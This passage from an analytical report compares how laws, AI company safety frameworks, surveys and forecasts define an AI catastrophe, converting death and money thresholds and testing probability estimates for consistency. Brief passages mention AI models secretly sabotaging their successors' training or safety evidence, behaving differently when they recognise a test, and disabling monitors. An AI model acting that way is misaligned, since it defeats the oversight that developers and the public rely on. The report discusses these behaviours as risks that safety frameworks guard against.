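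OpenAI's last test closely follows Meta's "instantaneous or irremediable" test, published two months earlier (Meta, 2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) keeps the wording. Meta requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects but, unlike OpenAI, sets no minimum number of deaths. The takeover could arguably qualify under Meta's test.

In practice, the takeover falls outside the areas that Meta covers, which are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off powerful AI systems, in a way that they "cannot feasibly regain". The takeover doesn't fit this definition because the party still controls its AI, even though voters have lost control of the party. Meta also says that harms that unfold gradually may not meet its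 tests, and it leaves them to other company processes. This seems to conflict with the "or" in "instantaneous or irremediable", which should include slow harms that nobody can remedy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) addresses sabotage by AI systems that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The irreversible change is in the probability of a catastrophe, so the sabotage need not have hurt anyone yet. This makes it the closest of the three to Greaves's definition. Anthropic is mainly concerned about models used inside AI companies, where they might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. It expects the concern to extend later to models used in government.

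Anthropic's clause could apply to the takeover if a model inside the election authority secretly altered the electoral roll. The clause covers systems that someone has deliberately directed towards sabotage, so the party's involvement wouldn't exclude the case. But the clause also requires the odds of a *global* catastrophe to rise, which is plausible if the country has a large nuclear arsenal but hard to argue otherwise.

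Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage, which differs from all three meanings above. Engineers might easily repair a hidden flaw once they found it, and people might be unable to remove the party from power even if everyone noticed its control.

Google's framework comes closest to covering the first stage of the takeover. In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), which could cover the tailored falsehoods if Google considered the harm severe. Choosing loyal judges is a different kind of activity, so a test of how well a model manipulates people would probably miss it.

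### Whether anyone could observe it in time

The main objection to such clauses is that nobody can tell when an event has met them. Calling a harm permanent means predicting that it will never end. In 1988, many observers thought East Germany's government was secure, but two years later the country no longer existed. Unnoticed sabotage is even harder to judge, because finding it usually makes it reversible.

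Vague terms also give companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and "irreversible" could easily be used in the same way.

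The argument for including irreversibility is that definitions without it would exclude the gravest outcomes. A framework that counted only deaths would rank a chemical attack that killed 2,000 people as worse than a bloodless and permanent world dictatorship. Stelling and colleagues give another reason to plan for such harm: aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but an irreversible global disaster would leave little or no opportunity to learn.

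The objection is strongest against legal penalties and forecasting questions, which need an event that somebody can verify. It is weaker against safety frameworks, because a company trying to prevent harm has to rely on early signs whether the harm is thousands of deaths or a permanent dictatorship. People can count deaths afterwards and check whether the signs were accurate, but probably nobody could ever confirm that a dictatorship was permanent.

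Meta offers a partial solution for loss of control. It argues that many of the eventual harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable", so it tracks failures in two controls that would have to break first, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in use. Evaluators can already test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether it can disable a monitor. The approach assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended. This pessimistic assumption may produce false alarms, but a company can investigate them and carry on.

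For accumulative catastrophes, Kasirzadeh similarly suggests systems to monitor for early signs that society is becoming fragile, but leaves open where to set the critical thresholds. In the election case, the controls to monitor would include independent courts, an accurate electoral roll and a free press. Outsiders can monitor these, but an AI developer can't test them in a laboratory before it releases a model.

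## Putting the definitions on one scale

Deaths and dollars are the units that most numerical definitions share, though they are poor measures of a permanent dictatorship. The table below lists eleven of these definitions from lowest death toll to highest. It includes two that companies have since dropped, Anthropic's from 2023 and the one in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), because few companies have ever published a figure. OpenAI's row may soon be out of date, since Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

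| Definition | People | Money | Time window | Single-incident rule | Causal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | None | Yes | Model materially contributes, through conduct on a list |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | Same | Same | None | Yes | Same, but the list adds cyber weapons |
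| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | None | Yes | Model materially contributes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event (2026) | At least 50 dead | At least $100 billion | None, but must happen by the end of 2050 | Refers to an event | AI causes it |
| xAI (August 2025, superseded) | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion in damages | None | Refers to "events" | Results from a user's request; weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism only |
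| Metaculus question | 1,000 dead | $200 billion | None, but must happen by 2032 | No | AI causes it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | None | No | "Enabled by frontier AI" |
| Anthropic (2023, superseded) | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions in damage | None | No | Model directly causes it, and it would not have happened otherwise |
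| Saeri and colleagues (2025 survey) | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | 2025 to 2030 | No | Harm occurs from a particular AI risk |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) | 10 million dead is enough; 10,000 is not | $10 trillion is enough; $10 billion is not | None | Refers to an event | Any cause |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022) | More than 10% of humanity, about 800 million | None | Five years | No | AI causes it, in the question about AI |

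New York's definition will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no row because it contains no figures. The same is true of the current frameworks of Anthropic, Google and Meta, and of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

### From 50 deaths to 800 million

The thresholds of 50 and 2,000 deaths would be indistinguishable on an ordinary chart that ran to 800 million. A logarithmic scale separates them, because each step of one is a tenfold increase. The next table gives each threshold's position on that scale and its money figure divided by its death toll. It leaves out the FRONTIER Act, whose figures match SB 53's, and Anthropic's 2023 definition, whose figures are close to those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

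| Definition | Deaths | Position on log scale | Money | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | 1.7 | $1 billion | $20 million per casualty |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 50 | 1.7 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | 50 | 1.7 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| xAI, August 2025 | 100 | 2.0 | $1 billion | $10 million |
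| Metaculus question | 1,000 | 3.0 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2,000, including grave injuries | 3.3 | $200 billion | $100 million per casualty |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | 6.0 | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, upper point | 10 million | 7.0 | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 800 million | 8.9 | None | None |

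The thresholds in laws and company documents all lie between 1.7 and about 3.3, while the surveys that use the word "catastrophe" start at 6. The gap is a factor of about 500. Manifold's market on disasters that kill 100,000 people falls inside it, but no law, framework or survey in the table does. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed roughly 230,000 people. A disaster with that death toll would be far above every legal and company threshold, but it would not be a catastrophe in either survey unless it also did enough financial or political damage.

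### What the figures imply about the value of a life

The dollars per death implied by these definitions differ by up to a factor of 20,000. The definitions at the two extremes both set the money threshold at $100 billion, but Saeri and colleagues set the death threshold at one million, while the Forecasting Research Institute sets it at 50.

OpenAI's ratio is approximate because "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are vague. With 9,000 casualties and $200 billion, it would be about $22 million per casualty, and with 2,000 casualties and $900 billion, it would be $450 million.

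US government agencies have an official figure to compare these with, the value of a statistical life. In an example from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

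The latest figures are a little higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The US health department's central estimate for 2026 is $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

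xAI's $10 million and SB 53's $20 million both fall within that range, though probably by chance. When California's drafters halved the number of casualties and kept the $1 billion, they doubled the implied value of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million, apparently without anyone remarking on it. At $14.1 million per death, $1 billion is equivalent to about 71 deaths, reasonably close to the law's 50 casualties. But $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,100 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 50 deaths is about 140 times lower than that, and Saeri and colleagues' million is about 140 times higher.

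The comparison is limited because the official values come from what Americans would pay to avoid small risks, which may be a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid a million deaths. The values also depend on income. Kearsley assumes the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, and applying the same rule across countries would give a world average of perhaps $2 million to $4 million. By that standard, Bostrom and Cirkovic's $1 million is much less strange. However, every definition in the table counts a death in a poor country the same as one in a rich country.

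### What an "or" does and does not mean

A drafter who writes "50 deaths or $1 billion" may have set each threshold separately, at a level that seemed serious enough, without believing that the two are equally bad. Saeri and colleagues, for example, set their dollar threshold at $100 billion to exclude damage that AI was already doing. They warn that the different harms at each level of their scale may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

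The ratio is still useful because it shows which threshold an event is likely to cross first. If an event's damage per death is above the definition's ratio, it will reach the money threshold before the death threshold as it grows. The invented blackout from the first section killed 300 people and cost $40 billion, or about $133 million per death. As it grew, a similar but smaller blackout would therefore reach SB 53's money threshold before its death threshold, provided the damage was to property. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it would reach the death threshold first.

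A definition with a low ratio is mostly financial in practice. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 and cost about $125 billion. That cost would make it catastrophic on Saeri and colleagues' scale, although its death toll was far below the million they specify. The researchers acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. Experts who concentrated on financial loss were in effect answering a question about very expensive events.

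### Three real disasters

Past disasters can test whole definitions, including the parts that a ratio leaves out. As far as anyone knows, AI caused none of these three, but they are useful tests because they damaged different things.

- **Covid-19:** Official counts put the death toll at about 7 million, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund estimated that the pandemic would cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.
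- **NotPetya:** In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, and there were no known deaths.
- **Bhopal:** In December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal leaked toxic gas. The Indian government has counted 5,295 deaths. Amnesty International estimated that at least 7,000 people died within three days and another 15,000 over the next two decades. Union Carbide, the American company behind the plant, paid $470 million in a settlement in 1989.

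Suppose that a frontier model's advice materially contributed to each disaster, but that the people it advised stayed in control of the model. Since the origin of Covid-19 is disputed, suppose also that the virus escaped from ordinary medical research. In the table, a material contribution is enough to meet a definition that requires AI to "cause" the harm but doesn't say "directly", and the deadlines for forecast events don't apply.

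| Definition | Covid-19 | NotPetya | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, not a weapon | No, people directed the attack | No, an accident |
| FRONTIER Act | No, not a weapon | Probably, if the model's help was not publicly available | No, an accident |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | Yes | No, too small | Yes |
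| xAI, August 2025 | No, not a weapon | Yes, if an attack by a state can be cyberterrorism | No, an accident |
| Metaculus question | Yes | No, too small | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | No, too small | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2023 | No, not directly caused | No, for the same reason and too small | No, not directly caused |
| Saeri and colleagues | Yes | No, too small | No, too small |
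| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Yes, on money; on deaths, it depends on the count | No, too small | No by the official count; unclear by Amnesty's |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | No, too small | No, too small | No, too small |

SB 53 has the lowest threshold in the table, but it excludes all three disasters because none involved the conduct it lists. Covid-19, which killed millions of people, and Bhopal both far exceed the threshold of 50 deaths, and NotPetya probably exceeds the threshold of $1 billion in property losses. As Counsel Stack reproduces the statute, the clause on expert help covers only "the creation or release" of a weapon, so a laboratory accident doesn't qualify. Covid-19 would count if terrorists had built the virus with a model's expert help, and NotPetya probably would if a model had carried out the attack without meaningful human supervision.

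OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same numbers but gives the opposite result. Its definition has no such list, and its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers "attacks or accidents". Two people who know both documents only by the shorthand "50 deaths or $1 billion" could therefore disagree about every disaster in the table.

Some definitions exclude Covid-19 because of how it happened. Of the rest, only the tournament's excludes it for being too small. The pandemic would have had to kill roughly 50 to 110 times as many people, depending on the death count used, to reach the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. NotPetya counts only under definitions with a $1 billion threshold, and even an attack ten times as costly would barely reach the next threshold. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, it falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic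 financial loss.

### Where conversions go wrong

Counting serious injuries as deaths can make a threshold look higher than it is. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and severely injured about 50. That would probably meet SB 53's casualty threshold, but it is well below every threshold that counts only deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) covers the value of preventing injuries as well as deaths, and economists usually value an injury at a fraction of a death. If a serious injury counted as a tenth of a death, SB 53's minimum of 51 casualties would be equivalent to between about 5 and 51 deaths, depending on how many victims survived. The weight given to injuries matters even more for Bhopal, because the Indian government has counted more than half a million injured people, about 100 times the number of dead.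 Most of those injuries were minor or temporary, so the result also depends heavily on what "serious" means.

Property damage is also much narrower than economic loss. Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars in lost output but destroyed very little property, so it would count for little toward SB 53's money threshold, while easily exceeding the economic damage threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. NotPetya is harder to classify. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance after the attack, but such policies often cover interrupted business as well as ruined equipment, so we can't tell from the claim how much property Merck lost. According to MIT's summary of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts considered property damage, infrastructure damage and financial loss as separate kinds of harm, so it is unclear how an expert should have rated a disaster that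 destroyed $60 billion of buildings and cost businesses another $60 billion in sales.

Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed money threshold but doesn't affect a threshold counted in deaths. Some American laws adjust for this. Kearsley reports that every year the health department updates a $100 million threshold from a 1995 law on the costs of federal rules. That threshold is now about $193 million. If prices rise as much over the next 30 years, SB 53's $1 billion will be worth only about $520 million in today's money. The health department also expects the value of a statistical life to reach $15.6 million by 2035, even without inflation, because incomes are rising. The official value is now below the $20 million per casualty that SB 53 implies, but with inflation at the same rate it would pass $20 million in roughly a decade.

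The same problem affects comparisons with the past. Union Carbide's settlement was less than $500 million when it paid, but it would exceed $1 billion in 2025 prices. Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion threshold was equivalent to about $13.6 trillion by 2022, almost exactly the IMF's estimate for the pandemic. Covid-19 therefore clearly exceeds their threshold before adjusting for inflation but roughly equals it afterwards.

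A threshold set as a share of humanity rises as the population grows. The United Nations expects the world population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s, when a tenth of humanity would be about a billion people. A forecast for 2100 that uses the tournament's 10% threshold therefore corresponds only roughly to 800 million deaths. Converting the share to a fixed number is even more misleading for older disasters. The Black Death meets the 10% threshold, but a threshold of 800 million deaths would exclude it, because it probably killed fewer than 200 million people from a much smaller population.

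Whether an event counts as a catastrophe can depend on whether delayed deaths are included. Bhopal's official toll is clearly too small for Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, but adding the deaths that Amnesty attributed to the gas over the following 20 years moves the disaster into their undefined middle range. A one-year time window would exclude most of those later deaths. None of the definitions adjusts for how long victims would otherwise have lived, so a pandemic that mostly kills old people counts the same as an equally deadly one that mostly kills children. The health department's method for valuing years of life does adjust for this. With future years discounted at 3%, it values a victim who would otherwise have lived another ten years at about $5 million, compared with $14.1 million for the average statistical life.

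Statistical deaths are harder still, because nobody can identify the victims. Suppose a faulty AI system raises the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for 10 million people, so that about 100 more people die each year. An economist would count these deaths, but a court applying SB 53 might want proof that a particular incident killed particular people. Even agencies used to valuing such deaths may stop. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on some of the health effects of ozone and fine particles. The agency said the values were too uncertain, but leaving them out of the calculation has the same effect as setting them to zero.

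## Whether the probability estimates contradict one another

In 2022, the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. In 2025, the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. At least one of these groups seems to be badly wrong.

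Estimates can be this far apart for three reasons. They may contradict each other logically, so that nobody could consistently believe both. They may describe different events. Or the people who made them may disagree about the same event. A reader can't tell which reason applies from the size of the gap, and so has to compare the events before comparing the numbers.

### The nesting test

Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so killing at least 10,000 can't be more probable than killing at least 1,000. In general, if every case of A is also a case of B, then *P*(A) ≤ *P*(B). Exceedance probability can therefore only fall or stay level as the death-toll threshold rises. Similarly, a catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2050, so the probability can't fall as the deadline moves later.

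Forecasts sometimes fail this test. In one series of Manifold markets on AI disasters before 2029, the price was once 56% for at least 10,000 deaths but 55% for at least 1,000. A trader could have bought "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 55 cents and "no" on 10,000 deaths for 44 cents. Together, these bets would have cost 99 cents and paid at least $1 whatever happened. Fewer than 15 people had traded in each market, so probably nobody had noticed.

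Estimates for nested events contradict each other only if the narrower event is given the higher probability, but people often see a contradiction where there is only a large gap. The blog post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* lists Metaculus forecasts that "seem to contradict each other", including a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 and an implied 12.16% chance that the population will fall by more than 95%. These two numbers are compatible, because extinction is itself a fall of more than 95%. Someone who believes both must think that only about 1 in 40 such collapses would end in extinction. That isn't unreasonable, since 5% of humanity is still 400 million people.

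Who answered also matters. If the same people answer both questions and each person's estimates pass the nesting test, the group's median and mean will pass it too. If different people answer, a failure may show only that the groups disagree.

### What has to match first

The nesting test works only if one event lies inside the other, and a higher death toll doesn't guarantee that. The time horizon, cause, conditions and units of harm must also match, or differ only in ways that make the event with the higher toll narrower.

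In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance by 2100 if it is slow. These estimates don't contradict each other, even though the later deadline has the lower probability, because they are conditional on different rates of AI progress. Estimates can also differ in how directly AI must cause the harm. A million deaths in a war that AI helped to start would not count as 1,000 deaths "directly caused" by AI, so a forecaster could think the million deaths more likely without contradiction.

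Two definitions that each count either deaths or financial damage can look comparable while covering different events. Saeri and colleagues describe their survey results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, and cite the Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The Metaculus forecast was 25% by 2032, close to the survey's highest figure of 21.5%. But a loss of $150 billion would count only in the survey, and a disaster with 5,000 deaths and little damage would count only on Metaculus. The gap between the two numbers, whether small or large, is therefore weak evidence about whether the two groups agree.

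Careless paraphrase can make compatible estimates seem to contradict each other. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance within five years of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm "that could kill millions". Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, gave a combined estimate of 10% for the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. A reader who took the Axios figure as a forecast of millions of deaths would find twice the probability in half the time, which would come close to failing the nesting test. But the survey Axios reported on also counts financial and political harm, so the two estimates don't conflict.

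### The tournament and the MIT study

The estimates from the tournament and from Saeri and colleagues' survey do not contradict each other. If AI killed a tenth of humanity by 2030, the toll would far exceed the million deaths that are enough to count as a catastrophe in the survey, and the disaster would presumably fall under at least one of the survey's 24 risks. The tournament's event is therefore one way that at least one of the 24 risks could cause a catastrophe, so it should have the lower probability, and it does.

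The survey's 10% figures assume that governments and organisations add no new protections, while the tournament made no such assumption. This difference could matter if the numbers were close, but even when the experts assumed "pragmatic" protections, they gave the most dangerous risks a 12% chance of catastrophe, far above 0.35%.

Saeri and colleagues attribute the tournament's lower numbers to its stricter definition, which requires 800 million deaths rather than the survey's one million. That explains part of the difference, but the survey's dollar threshold probably matters at least as much. Someone who accepted both the tournament's 0.35% and the survey's 21.5% would have to think that at most 1 in 60 of the survey's catastrophes would kill a tenth of humanity. With the superforecasters' 0.01% instead of 0.35%, the limit falls to 1 in 2,000. Both ratios are believable if many of the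 survey's catastrophes are $100 billion losses in which few people die.

The three years between the two exercises probably explain little of the difference between their estimates. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a probability of between 0.08% and 1% that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, depending on the speed of AI progress. The tournament experts' estimate of 0.35% falls inside that range.

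Two other estimates are harder to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 2026 panel about an AI event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, or about 18% with the superforecasters' figures. If one counts only deaths and dollars from single events, every catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey would also meet the institute's definition, so those catastrophes should be rarer. Yet their experts gave a higher probability, 21.5% by 2030, to a catastrophe from a single risk, dangerous AI capabilities.

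The estimates still don't logically contradict each other, because different people gave them and the product of two medians is only a rough guide. The survey also covers harms that the institute's question leaves out, such as a total surveillance state, and it counts losses that build up over five years. But if the survey's experts were thinking mainly of sudden disasters, the two panels do disagree.

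### The chance of at least one catastrophe

If eighteen risks each have a 10% chance of occurring, whether at least one is nearly certain to occur depends almost entirely on how the risks are related.

If each of the 18 has exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be below 10%, because each risk lies inside the event "at least one". That minimum applies if all 18 would happen together or not at all. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, so the chance of at least one is:

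1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The probability of at least one catastrophe could even be 100%, if the catastrophes tended to exclude one another. With the survey's real figures, the minimum rises to 21.5%, the average estimate for dangerous capabilities, which was the highest-rated risk. Each expert who rated that risk must give "at least one" a probability at least as high to be consistent, so the average of their answers must be at least as high too.

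If the risks share a cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe can be much lower than if they were independent. Suppose each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if efforts to make AI safe fail badly everywhere, and no chance otherwise. If the chance of that failure is 20%, each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%.

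The survey's risks overlap. One AI-designed weapon could belong to two categories, and competition between developers, which is also on the list, is more a possible cause of other disasters than a separate disaster. If a company rushed out an unsafe model and criminals used it to shut down hospitals across a continent, an expert might count that attack under four categories.

The survey didn't include a question about the 85% figure, but many respondents would probably reject that number, given that the institute's experts put the probability of a much less deadly event over a similar period at only about 16%.

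Some of them might accept it, though, because the survey let them add up losses over five years. One expert wrote of the cost of discrimination by AI that even "pragmatic" protections "will struggle to keep it under $20 billion annually". At that rate, discrimination alone would reach the survey's financial threshold. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The answer could determine whether such losses reach the threshold.

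An expert who rejects 85% must accept either that the risks overlap heavily or that some of the separate 10% figures are too high. Asking directly about the chance of at least one catastrophe would have shown which.

### Why a curve can't convert one threshold into another

It is tempting to get round mismatched thresholds by drawing a curve. Deaths in wars and epidemics roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll divides the probability by the same factor. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The second event has about ten times as many deaths and is 5.6 times less probable. The curve through both points is:

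*N*(*x*) ≈ 0.0213 × (800 million / *x*)^0.75

For a toll of a million, this gives 3.2. A probability can't exceed 100%, so *N* must be the expected number of events. The superforecasters would then seem to expect about three AI disasters by 2100 that each kill at least a million people.

That number isn't ridiculous in itself. Three events spread evenly would mean about a one-in-three chance per decade, and one of Samotsvety's forecasters gave 40% for a similar event. But the same method gives very odd results when applied to the tournament's other medians.

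| Forecasts | AI kills a tenth of humanity | AI causes extinction | Implied events with a million deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3 |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 7 |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 64 |

The curves imply that the superforecasters expect 64 of these disasters by 2030 but only three by 2100, which is impossible. The 2030 curve is much steeper because the forecasters thought extinction by then was a hundred times less likely than a catastrophe. A steeper curve rises faster towards small disasters, so the method predicts more million-death disasters when people are more confident that AI won't cause extinction soon.

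The 2100 curve also fails at lower thresholds. It implies more than 5,000 AI disasters by 2100, or more than one a week, when extended down to 50 deaths. The median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 30% chance that none would happen by 2050, and that question also counted events that cost $100 billion. If the curve is extended upwards, it gives a 0.07% chance that AI will kill 80 billion people, which is about ten times the world's population.

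Two points always fit a power law perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. There are also good reasons to think AI disasters wouldn't follow a power law. A system that escaped human control might do little damage or kill nearly everyone, with few outcomes in between. Smaller disasters might also make larger ones less likely. Some of the institute's panelists expected warning events to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The medians also may not describe any one person's beliefs, since the forecaster with the median estimate for catastrophe may not have the median estimate for extinction.

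The nesting test can convert an estimate for one threshold into a limit on the estimate for another. A 2.13% chance of 800 million deaths means that the chance of a million deaths is at least 2.13%, and an estimate for a low threshold sets a maximum for every higher one. A more precise conversion requires asking the forecasters.

### Where people really do disagree

Some estimates differ even when everything else about them matches. In the follow-up to the tournament, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Each estimate may be consistent with its group's other beliefs, but nobody can accept both, and averaging them would produce a forecast that neither group holds.

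Participants in the tournament disagreed more widely than its medians suggest. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into annual risks. The annual risk at the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the one at the 5th. Over the whole period, the risk ranged from roughly one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The calculation excludes seven people who gave exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Grilo calls those answers unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident, but supposes the forecasters meant an astronomically small number.

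The individual forecasts behind Samotsvety's 10% also vary widely, from 1% to 40%. The forecaster at 40% assumed a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. A colleague who thought superintelligence unlikely in that time could accept the other two estimates and still reach a much lower total, so at least part of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will improve. Another forecaster admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range.

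Surveys that ask almost the same question can get different answers even when the respondents don't really disagree. Part of the gap between the Harvard audience's 50% and the AI researchers' 5% may come from the answer format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the audience chose from ranges, while the researchers could type any number. Part may also come from timing, because AI improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

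### Can people judge the size of a disaster?

All of these comparisons assume that people notice how large an event is when they estimate its probability. Experiments give some reason to doubt this. In a 1990s study, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The study was about value, but probability judgments can go wrong in a similar way.

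Adding detail to an event can even raise people's estimates of its probability, though it can't make the event more likely. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, though the second event can't happen without the first. Similarly, in 2023 AI researchers gave a higher median probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances of any kind.

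The researchers' answers about timing also seem inconsistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that their median date for AI matching humans at every task was 2047, while their date for the full automation of human labour was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to explain.

They also gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes a mean probability of 9%, but gave extinction or permanent disempowerment 16.2%. The wider category got the lower probability, even though the question about it assumed that superhuman AI would arrive. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, each participant answered two of the four questions about such outcomes, so some probably contradicted themselves, unless many of them think permanent disempowerment isn't extremely bad. One likely reason is that dividing 100% among five outcomes forces people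 to leave some probability for good ones, while the question about extinction stood alone.

People usually give a higher total probability for an event when they judge its parts separately. Tversky and Koehler found in 1994 that students gave a 58% chance that a random death was due to natural causes. When the students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. It may also have raised the figures from Saeri and colleagues, who split AI's dangers into 24 parts, although their experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers.

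Asking one panel about several thresholds removes some of these problems. The same people answer every question, so differences between the answers can't come from differences between groups, and respondents can see the contradiction if they give a million deaths a higher probability than a thousand. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came close to this in 2026. Its experts took size into account, giving 62% for the smaller event by 2050 but at most 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity, even if AI progress is rapid. However, two thresholds so far apart don't show where between them the probability falls.

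A panel could fill that gap with a chain of questions. Forecasters would give the chance that AI kills at least 1,000 people in one event, then the chance that such an event kills a million, then the chance that an event of that size kills a tenth of humanity. If someone answered 30%, 10% and 2%, the chances of reaching the three thresholds would be 30%, 3% and 0.06%. Each estimate after the first is the previous one multiplied by a probability, so it can't be larger, and the estimates would pass the nesting test. They could still be wrong, and an error in the first would carry through to the other two.

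## From a harm threshold to a dangerous capability evaluation

Forecasts of this kind describe the risk from AI as a whole. A company about to release a particular model needs to know whether that model could help cause severe harm. Most of its evidence is test scores, and no test measures deaths, so the company has to work out which scores are cause for concern.

### How a death toll becomes a test score

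An industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI describes the usual process in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts either start with a disaster and ask how AI might contribute to it, or start with a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The resulting threat models help them choose capability thresholds, and evaluators then test whether a model has reached one. An invented example has five links:

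- **Harm threshold:** a single cyberattack that causes $1 billion in losses.
- **Threat model:** a criminal gang uses the model to shut down dozens of hospitals at once.
- **Capability threshold:** the model can attack a well-defended network with little human help.
- **Test:** 40 exercises in which the model tries to break into practice networks.
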